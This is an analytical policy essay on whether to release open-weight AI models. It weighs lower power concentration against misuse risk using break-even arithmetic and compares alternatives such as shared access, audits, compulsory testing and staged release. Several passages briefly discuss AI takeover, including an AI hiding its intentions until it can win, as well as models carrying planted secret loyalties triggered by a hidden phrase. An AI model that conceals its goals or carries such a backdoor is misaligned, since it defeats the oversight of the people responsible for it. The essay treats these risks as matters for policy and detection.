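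The best reason to reject Greenblatt's conclusion is that safety researchers may not need the dangerous models. One reader said they had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. Greenblatt replied that he expected researchers to use somewhat bigger models in future, but accepted that there was a substantial chance further open models would hardly matter. He also accepted that the benefits would be much lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. If smaller models or access to closed ones were enough, researchers could get most of the benefit without the expected deaths.

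He would not campaign for or against these releases. He wanted developers to keep their safety promises, remove dangerous virology from training data, and support stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. He thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help.

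Scott Alexander also opposes spending political effort on a ban, but for political reasons. In an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, written after he had become less worried about open weights, he argued that the public resents preparing for disasters but demands action as soon as a small one happens. He concluded that campaigners should press for early action only when it would be too late to act after the first small disaster. He thinks this is true of AI takeover, because a very intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

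He does not think it is true of hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects a warning there too, since most bioterrorists are incompetent and the median attack on a list he consulted killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so somebody who would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban open weights.

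Alexander admits that this warning might never come. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while AI is only slightly useful. If serious attempts happen once every two years on average, and AI goes from slightly useful to extremely dangerous in six months, the chance of any attempt during those six months is only 22 per cent (1 − e^(−0.25)). He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough.

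If open models added a 0.3 per cent chance of a pandemic each year, a rate based on Greenblatt's figures, there would be about a 97 per cent chance of no such pandemic in ten years. People might take those quiet years as proof that the models were safe. Greenblatt also fears that an early attack might encourage others, as one mass shooting can inspire another.

A ban imposed after the first attack would come too late to remove the model the attacker used. It could stop developers from releasing a stronger one, but thousands of people might already have copies of the old one, and some might find ways to make it more dangerous. Waiting for smaller harms before imposing a ban is reasonable for hacking, where victims can usually repair their systems and recover, but it is much harder to justify for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

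## Weighing less concentration against more risk

Sharing AI research can make a lasting monopoly less likely and a catastrophe more likely. Someone who accepts both claims still has to decide whether the benefit outweighs the added risk.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an act of sharing lowers the chance of a lasting monopoly over advanced AI by *x* percentage points, and raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by less cautious actors by *y* points. If *M* is how bad the monopoly would be and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be, sharing prevents an expected harm of *x* × *M* and adds an expected harm of *y* × *C*. It is worthwhile if

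*x* / *y* > *C* / *M*

Suppose sharing research lowers the chance of a monopoly by 1 percentage point (*x*) and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 points (*y*). Out of 1,000 possible futures, sharing would prevent ten monopolies and cause two catastrophes, so it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe is less than five times as bad as the monopoly. Nobody has measured *x* or *y*, so these values and all the later ones are illustrative.

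The fall in the chance of monopoly and the rise in the chance of catastrophe have to be measured over the same period. Released weights stay in circulation, so if they add 0.02 points of risk every year, they add 0.2 points in ten years and about 1 point in fifty. If sharing also lowered the chance of monopoly by 1 point over those fifty years, it would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were no worse than the monopoly. The yearly risk might fall, though, as defences against an old model improve.

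The rule also leaves out ordinary benefits such as cheaper software. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but they note that few studies have measured the economic effect of open-weight AI. If a model is too weak to prevent a monopoly or cause a catastrophe, the decision depends on these benefits.

### Three acts of sharing

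The table compares three things a leading developer might do. Its values reflect a judgement about which acts do more good or harm.

| Act | Fall in chance of monopoly (*x*) | Rise in chance of catastrophe (*y*) | Worthwhile if the catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a training method | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | less than 2 times as bad |
| Releasing a leading model's weights | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | less bad than the monopoly |
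| Giving a technique to universities alone | 0.02 points | 0.002 points | less than 10 times as bad |

Suppose a leading developer has ten times as many chips as a follower and discovers a training method that doubles the effective compute it gets from each chip. While the method is secret, the leader has 20 times the follower's effective compute. Publishing it cuts that advantage to ten times. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year for both developers, the follower's lag shrinks from about 14.5 months (ln 20 / ln 12 years) to about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 12 years).

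If the follower discovers the method and publishes it, the leader's advantage instead grows from five times to ten, and the follower's lag from about eight months to 11. When DeepSeek publishes a method, it helps other followers but may also help OpenAI stay ahead of DeepSeek.

Because chips are expensive, only developers with data centres, including careless ones, gain from shared research, so the main danger is a closer race between them. Bostrom argues that openness could also leave less time to prepare for advanced AI. He thinks safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so more openness would speed up other research more than safety research. He expects a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development.

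If a leading developer releases its model's weights when the best open model is four months behind, everyone who can run the new model gains four months of progress at once. They fall behind again when the developer finishes its next model, which its staff may already be using. Rival leading developers gain least because they have similar models, while small companies, courts, foreign armies and criminals gain much more.

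The cost of hardware is the only limit on who benefits. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but be unable to use it. But people can rent chips, and hardware gets cheaper, so this barrier weakens with time.

The main danger of spreading AI research is misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of control over AI off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. That is reasonable for the models they considered, but we can't infer much from it about much more capable ones.

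If only universities received, in confidence, a training method that halves the compute needed, a university with 1,000 chips could repeat GPT-5's final training run in about two and a half years instead of five. It still could not compete with OpenAI. Sharing a method for detecting secret loyalties in a model would do more to help academics scrutinize the leading developers.

Universities are also bad at keeping secrets, since academics build careers by publishing and often move to companies. If 50 universities each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking the technique in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). A leaked training method has the same effect as a published one. With that risk included, sharing the technique is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is less than about 2.1 times as bad as the monopoly, rather than ten times. A leak would matter much less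 for a technique that only helps people examine models.

### What would reverse the answer

The case for sharing depends on what AI can do, because dangerous abilities may not arrive together. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen but can't replace soldiers or researchers. Nobody could use it to take over a country, so releasing it would do little to prevent a monopoly but might cause a pandemic. Once AI can replace soldiers and researchers, a monopoly becomes much more dangerous and the case for sharing grows stronger.

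People often defend a release on the grounds that others would reach the same capability anyway, but Commey shows that this is a stronger defense for some groups than for others. He assumes that each group obtains an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a constant yearly rate, λ. The probability that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which is also how much a release raises its chance of having the capability by then. With his illustrative rates, the increase after one year is 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries (e^(−0.95)), 50 for ordinary defenders (e^(−0.7)), and nearly 100 for amateur criminals, who have few ways of finding a substitute.

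The same reasoning applies to concentration, because the rich companies and governments best able to restrain a leader are also the most likely to obtain a substitute without its help. If they have an 80 per cent chance of doing so and amateurs have no chance, *x* falls from 1 point to 0.2 while *y* stays at 0.2. Sharing is then no longer worthwhile if the catastrophe is worse than the monopoly. If the substitute is itself an open-weight model, amateurs get it too, so *x* and *y* both fall by 80 per cent. The break-even ratio stays at five, but the decision matters much less.

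When progress is faster, the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage, so a release that closes the lag removes more. But if capability doubled every month, the leader would be twice as capable as the released model a month later, so one release would restrain it only briefly. Defenders would also have less time to prepare before the next model. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for continually sharing research with followers that have enough chips much more than it strengthens the case for a single release of weights.

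A shorter lag also leaves a leader less time to pause for safety work, and it can rule out precautions that make an AI perform worse. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept this handicap for a while, but one with a close rival might not. So *y* could rise sharply when the lead becomes too short for a necessary precaution. If followers are already only weeks behind, the leader has already lost the time for that precaution, and sharing research adds less risk.

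The offence-defence balance can change *y* just as much. If defence is so hard that *y* is 1 point instead of 0.2, the break-even falls from five to one. Fogelson and colleagues make a related point about AI systems that don't do what people want. If a single such system can cause a catastrophe, the worst system in the world matters most, and spreading powerful models is alarming. If well-behaved systems can defend against it, the average behaviour of AI systems matters more, and spreading them may help.

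A developer can also lower *y* before releasing a model. Tse and colleagues report that, compared with models given safeguards after training, models trained without hazardous material are much harder to teach that material later. They also do no worse on unrelated tasks. A user can still give such a model dangerous documents to work from. But a model might be worth releasing without detailed knowledge of viruses even if it would be too risky to release with it.

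The answer also depends on who would otherwise dominate. Amodei fears China's government more than an American company. If sharing lowered the chance of an American company's monopoly by one percentage point but raised the chance of Chinese domination by half a point, and Chinese domination were twice as bad, the two effects would cancel out, leaving no gain to set against the extra risk of catastrophe.

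A reckless monopolist could also cause a catastrophe. If one monopoly in ten would end in catastrophe, preventing 1 point of monopoly also prevents 0.1 points of catastrophe. This lowers *y* from 0.2 to 0.1, so sharing is worthwhile if a catastrophe is less than ten times as bad as a monopoly.

### How bad each outcome would be

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about *C* and *M*. "Catastrophe" might mean human extinction or a pandemic like Covid-19, and a tyranny might last forever or collapse after a few centuries. The table gives rough values for these outcomes, on a scale where the lives of 8 billion people equal 1. The values are based on the assumptions that tyranny makes every life a tenth less valuable and that humanity would otherwise last for 1,000 generations of equal size.

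| Outcome | Harm to people alive now | Harm over 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 1,000 |
| Permanent tyranny | 0.1 | 100 |
| Tyranny lasting ten generations | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pandemic that kills 30 million | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Extinction is ten times as bad as permanent tyranny whether or not future people count, because both outcomes would affect every future person. With a break-even of five, sharing would be worth an added risk of extinction only if tyranny took away more than a fifth of the value of life. Sharing would easily be worth an added risk of an ordinary pandemic.

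If the tyranny is temporary, counting future people makes extinction 1,000 times as bad as tyranny, and hardly any plausible reduction in the chance of tyranny would justify a higher risk of extinction. The comparison therefore depends more on whether AI would let a ruler stay in power forever than on whether future people count as much as present ones.

Waiting can be the better choice even when sharing passes the break-even test, because nobody can undo a release, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also stresses. Suppose *x* is 1 point and the catastrophe is 4.5 times as bad as the monopoly, but *y* is equally likely to be zero or 0.4. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.1 (1 − 0.2 × 4.5). If the developer waits a year to learn *y*, and the delay halves *x*, it can release only if *y* is zero, for an expected value of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Waiting loses its value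 if somebody could establish a monopoly during that year.

Others dispute how bad a monopoly would be. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if AI makes cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, the US and Chinese governments will have to monopolize AI. It suggests that most people would probably be all right, because AI would create so much wealth that a few mildly generous rulers could give everyone a good life. It adds that these rulers could deter ruthless colleagues by threatening to retaliate, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States.

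A commenter replied that rulers also enjoy dominating people. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained political power because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap weapons that favour attackers are a good thing. North Korea's citizens cannot threaten their government in this way. The commenter is more convincing about what unchecked rulers do than about the remedy, because an engineered virus can't be aimed at rulers the way a gun can and would kill ordinary people too.

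Some people doubt that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. If he is right, and the catastrophe is an AI takeover, *C* could be smaller than *M*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that several people on the forum had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. The comparison with a random person is also doubtful. People who seize power are probably crueller than average, but an AI that seized power would already have failed to behave as its designers intended.

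### Published attempts to weigh the two risks

Bostrom considered both dangers in 2017 and thought a closer race would increase the total risk to humanity's future, mainly because leaders would lose the chance to pause. He found a closer race easier to defend if only people alive today count, because it would make them more likely to receive a share of AI's benefits. Getting some share of an enormously rich civilization matters far more to any one person than how large that share is. Faster progress could also help people who would otherwise die before advanced AI arrived.

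Commey made the most detailed calculation. He compared keeping a model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions about 13 quantities, including how quickly adversaries find substitutes and how much harm opportunists do.

Releasing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7 per cent of cases when he narrowed the range of assumptions, and in 32.3 per cent when he widened it.

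Commey's results depended heavily on how much misuse by opportunists he assumed. Controlled access won in 2.5 per cent of cases when he assumed the least misuse and 38.2 per cent when he assumed the most. Concentration of power plays a much smaller part. Commey counts political capture, break-ins and service failures together as a single harm from controlled access, and sets that harm to zero in his main example. As he raised it, the share of cases in which controlled access won fell from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent. His work is therefore a good guide to who gains from delay, but it can't show how bad a monopoly or a catastrophe would be, because he has to assume those values.

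Other writers weigh the risks without quantifying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could upset the balance of power between states and make war more likely, and that its spread could help rogue groups cause a catastrophe. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes a supporter of open models who thinks proprietary systems that control what everyone reads and watches are more dangerous than any misuse of open ones. CSET itself calls for research to weigh the effects of open models, including whether they distribute power more evenly.

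In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the choice of futures as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". He thinks open weights probably won't last, but their possible benefits are large enough that he would give supporters a chance to show they can defend against misuse. His position depends on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone.

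### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The obvious objection is that *x* and *y* are guesses. If someone thinks releasing a model's weights would lower the chance of monopoly by 0.1 to 3 percentage points and raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 to 1 percentage point, the break-even could be anywhere between 0.1 and 60. Almost anyone could choose numbers in those ranges to support the policy they already wanted, and companies with money at stake have an incentive to do so.

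The rule can still expose inconsistent arguments. A supporter who says a release adds no danger because everybody will soon have the same capability can't also say that the release prevents a monopoly. An opponent who says secrecy will keep a capability from criminals for years has to accept that secrecy may also keep it from courts and rival companies. Anyone who treats every added risk of extinction as unacceptable also has to count the risk that a monopolist would cause extinction.

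Comparisons between acts of sharing are more reliable than the numbers behind them. Sharing a method for detecting secret loyalties is likely to do more good per unit of risk than sharing the weights of a model with knowledge of pathogens, whatever the true values are. Research could make some of the estimates more precise. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated groups need to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. All six concern misuse and defence. The effect of sharing on the chance of a lasting monopoly seems much harder to measure, because no one has yet held such a monopoly over advanced AI.

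## Ways to limit the leaders' power that spread less capability

Much of the risk of publishing a model's weights arises because the developer can no longer choose who uses them. Other proposals would restrain the leading developers while letting them keep control over who has access. Legislators and auditors could use the leaders' models, governments could test them, and competition authorities could stop the biggest companies from shutting out rivals. If these measures worked as well as spreading AI research, there would be little reason to accept the dangers of spreading it.

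### Access for legislatures, auditors and rivals

To prevent exclusive access, Forethought proposes letting several institutions use each powerful capability, under rules that depend on the capability. It would not widely share AI that designs weapons, but would have several government bodies oversee it. Hacking ability would go first to people who secure AI companies, armies and essential infrastructure, and to others later. Employees and auditors would get AI that does AI research, so that no executive could plant a secret loyalty that nobody else could find. Wherever possible, the public would get AI that is good at political strategy.

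If a developer did withhold a model of that last kind, Forethought thinks political parties, auditors, journalists, academics and trusted foreign governments should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Suppose a president's staff used the model to find a legal loophole for postponing an election. An opposition party with the same model could find the loophole too and ask a court to close it. Institutions that could not use the model should at least be able to read records of what others did with it.

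Giving legislators access to a model spreads little capability, because they can use it on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Forethought's recommendations concern who can use a capability, so a government could follow most of them without anyone releasing weights.

But if a parliamentary committee overseeing a company uses models on that company's servers, the company could read the committee's questions or quietly give it a weaker model. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and storing the fingerprint in several safe places, to reveal later tampering. An auditor could use the fingerprint to check that the committee had the same model as the executives. Putting a copy of the weights on the committee's own computers would make the committee more independent, but would also give spies another place to steal them from.

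A president who wanted to stay in power would have strong reason to shut the opposition out. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that many people would try to seize power only if they got an easy chance. It adds that safeguards already written into contracts are harder to drop because other powerful people would object. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a contract alone is weak protection against a government willing to retaliate.

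Shared access also does little for people outside the leading country. If the US government told a French hospital's supplier to switch off a model, the hospital would gain nothing from both parties in Congress being able to use it.

### Restricted programmes and evaluators inside companies

Anthropic already shares one dangerous capability selectively. It kept its Mythos Preview model off general sale and gave it to a coalition called Project Glasswing, whose founding members include the security company CrowdStrike. The members use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have a similar tool. Forethought recommends this order for hacking ability, with defenders getting it first. Open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, so the members could expect a head start of about that length.

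The programme does much less to limit Anthropic's own power, because Anthropic decides who joins and on what terms. A newspaper or foreign government outside the coalition is excluded from using a powerful hacking tool, just as it would be if a single company held it. The coalition is still somewhat safer than a single holder, since a plot would be harder to hide from several independent organizations. But its members received a tool for defending software, with no authority to inspect or overrule Anthropic. A programme that included a legislature's auditors and a rival laboratory would be a better check. The US government can also change who takes part in such programmes, as it did in June when it made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals.

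Outside evaluators who worked inside a company could examine models that the company never sells. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. An auditor with the training data could search for the examples that taught the model a hidden loyalty, whereas one who could only chat with the model might never find the phrase that triggers it.

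Outside evaluation spreads almost no capability, but the evaluators would rely on the company for access and perhaps for their pay. To limit the company's power, they would need the right to report their findings to someone who could act on them, such as a regulator or a court.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September includes a weaker version of this idea. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists internal controls, an internal team that checks them and an independent external auditor. A committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The controls focus on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. A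 company could therefore pass its audit even if its chief executive had sole use of its best model.

### Compulsory testing

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also thought that test results should determine whether open weights add danger, instead of governments deciding in advance. Any developer could then release the weights of a harmless model but would have to withhold a dangerous one.

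Testing models before release would reduce misuse more than it would limit the leaders' power. Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Tests before release would miss that model, and they would also miss a company's best model if the company kept it for its own research. If the law applied from the day a developer's staff began using a model, testers could also warn the government that one developer was pulling far ahead.

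The scheme could fail without China's cooperation, because developers there could go on releasing untested weights to everyone. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks Beijing might agree to limited cooperation because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

Testing could even increase concentration. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, that would equal 0.5% of a $1 billion training budget but 25% of a $20 million one. Exempting weak models protects most start-ups, but not a poorly funded developer whose model comes close to the leaders', which is the kind of follower that supporters of diffusion most want. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat",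 according to Baker Botts.

A government that can block a model also has power over its developer. It might delay the models of a company that refused a military contract and quickly approve those of a company whose owner was a friend of the president. Published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would make such favoritism harder. In August, five Democratic senators made a similar complaint about how the administration had restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they called the process "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it encourages customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models. They asked for a process set out in law.

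### Delayed and staged release of weights

A leader could publish a model's weights some time after it starts selling the model. How much capability this spreads depends on how long the leader waits. If open models are six months behind the leader and it waits two months, its release gives everyone four months of progress at once. If it waits a year, people will already be able to download a model about as good.

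Releasing a model after a long delay is therefore fairly safe, but for the same reason it does little to close the gap between leaders and followers. It would still let researchers look inside a model that a leader had actually sold, and would give customers who distrust Chinese models another choice. The developer would have to test the old model before releasing it, because it might still be better than open models at one dangerous skill.

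Leading developers have little reason to release capable open-weight models voluntarily. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, suggests offering them an exemption from competition law in return. That law limits what rival companies can agree with each other, and the leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. The institute would give it only to laboratories that promised to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

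A company that stopped releasing weights would lose its legal exemption, so the public would not have to rely on its goodwill. But the company could decide that its secrets were worth more than the exemption. The institute also admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property, which leaves only a narrow range. The exemption would help the leaders act together against distillation, one of the main ways followers keep up, so the trade might widen the gap that the releases were meant to narrow.

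In a staged release, more people get access at each step. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way in August. It first let approved security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then offered it to more people as an online service, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues use this example in their November framework, which sorts open-weight models into three zones.

A developer can release a green-zone model in full, because the risk stays acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards. The developer should release a yellow-zone model in stages, only to approved users, or as an online service while it evaluates the weights. It should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

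To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-funded group could train it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A closed model that completes one network attack in ten might be safe enough to sell, because its developer can ban customers who try to hack with it. An open model with the same ability might not be safe to release until hospitals and water companies had repaired their systems, perhaps a year later.

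The weakest part of the framework is its reliance on the developer's own judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the four factors together, with no separate test for each, and they expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. The developer also has money at stake, and nothing obliges it to follow the framework. Even an honest developer could be wrong about how long its safeguards will last. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

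A licence that forbids misuse does not remove the need for caution before release. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. They also want each developer to open its models in stages as it demonstrates safety.

Staged release makes open weights less dangerous, but outsiders gain lasting independence only at the final stage, because until then the developer can cut them off.

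### A public research commons

Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a publicly supported research commons. Governments, philanthropists and companies would give scientists computing power on the scale of the leading laboratories, access to the best models, and engineers to run everything. He compares this with the early internet, where Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build a service without asking a telephone company. The comparison is imperfect because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, whereas someone has to pay for each new AI model.

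By the same rough calculation as for a university, repeating GPT-5's final training run in 90 days would take about 21,000 chips. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the building and network, the commons would need just over $1 billion before it paid for electricity, staff or experiments. A rich country could afford that, but the leaders have advanced since GPT-5 and spend far more. Konwinski concedes the commons would not match their budgets. He hopes scarcity would push its scientists towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook.

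Universities can already supply courts and regulators with independent experts. A commons would supply more of them, but neither a commons nor a university could stop a coup.

How much capability it spreads depends on what it publishes. If it releases all its methods and weights, it is another open-weight developer, with the same risks. If it keeps its most capable models on its own computers, it spreads much less, but somebody has to decide which scientists get access. The leaders could refuse to lend it their models, and a government that paid for it could cut its budget or steer its research. Funding from several countries would protect it better.

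### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers and stop a dominant company from using exclusive contracts to shut out rivals. These measures spread no models and need only a court's approval, so they are among the safest ways to limit market power.

Antitrust enforcement is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled that Google had broken the law in August 2024. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double eleven times during a case that long. American law also allows a company to win a monopoly by having a better product, so a laboratory that pulled ahead through its own research might have done nothing illegal. The FTC's current investigation of leading AI companies covers unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts. No American competition case could limit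 the power of the US president or the Chinese state.

### Government policy in late 2026

The Trump administration supports American open-weight models. HeadTopics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, which reposts a Reuters story of 24 November, quotes a White House official as saying that "strong support" for these models is the administration's long-standing policy. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

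Stan (2026) reported in August, in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, that open-weight AI is not among the 15 technologies the White House calls critical to national security.

The administration's testing scheme is voluntary and mostly leaves out open models. In June Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August. Companies would submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports. Officials might review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply. The White House does not intend to publish the plan's details.

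The exemption makes some sense because closed models usually acquire dangerous abilities first. But mistakes about open models are harder to correct, which is a good reason to test the most capable ones before release.

By late November the US government had not restricted Chinese models, but officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose that they use them. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure would not stop anybody from downloading Qwen, but it might embarrass some companies into buying from American suppliers, which would slightly strengthen the leaders.

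The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill before Congress, would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile commentary in Chinese state media, says the bill would require the government to issue regular public warnings about models from "foreign adversaries". The bill appears to be H.R. 10152, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists as introduced on 27 August and sent to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

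Other proposals would put duties on developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would also override state AI laws, so states could no longer step in if Washington was lenient with a favoured company.

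Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* describes a Senate bill that would require developers of open and closed models to disclose their data collection and safeguards, and would have the FTC enforce the rules.

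The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test whether they can be made to misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Tse and colleagues explain that the Act also covers open models with systemic risk, and that anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become legally responsible for the new version. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

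As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took just over half that many, although the model scored nearly as well as GPT-5. European officials can also designate models below the threshold, and they may need to do so more often as followers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

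### Comparing the options

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. The last row shows the release of a leader's newest weights, for comparison.

| Measure | Power it disperses | Capability it spreads | Does it need the leaders' consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for legislatures, auditors and rivals | Much, within the leading country | Little | Yes, unless a law compels them |
| Restricted programmes such as Glasswing | Little | Some, to chosen partners | Yes |
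| Evaluators inside companies | Some, if they can report freely | Almost none | Yes, unless a law compels them |
| Compulsory testing | Little, or some if it covers unreleased models | None | No, but it needs a willing government |
| Leaders' weights after a year | Little | Little | Yes |
| Staged release of a new model's weights | Some, at the last stage | Much, at the last stage | Yes for leaders' models, no for followers' |
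| Research commons | Some | Little, or much if it publishes everything | Only to use the leaders' models |
| Competition law | Some, in markets | None | No |
| Immediate release of a leader's newest weights | Some, mostly among customers and smaller institutions | Much | Yes |

Shared access backed by law would probably do more to stop a coup than releasing a leading developer's model weights, and would give criminals much less capability. So in a country whose legislature and courts can enforce such a law, the claim that no safer measure would be as effective is weak.

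The claim is stronger when the government is the danger or when the people who need protection live abroad. A president who controls the leading models can ignore auditors and deny the opposition access, but cannot easily delete a model that millions of people have downloaded. Judge Guillou, whom American sanctions have cut off from digital services, can run an open model even though he has no say in whether the US passes a law on shared access. Developers behind the leaders can also release models without the leaders' consent, whereas most of the safer measures need that consent or a government willing to compel it.
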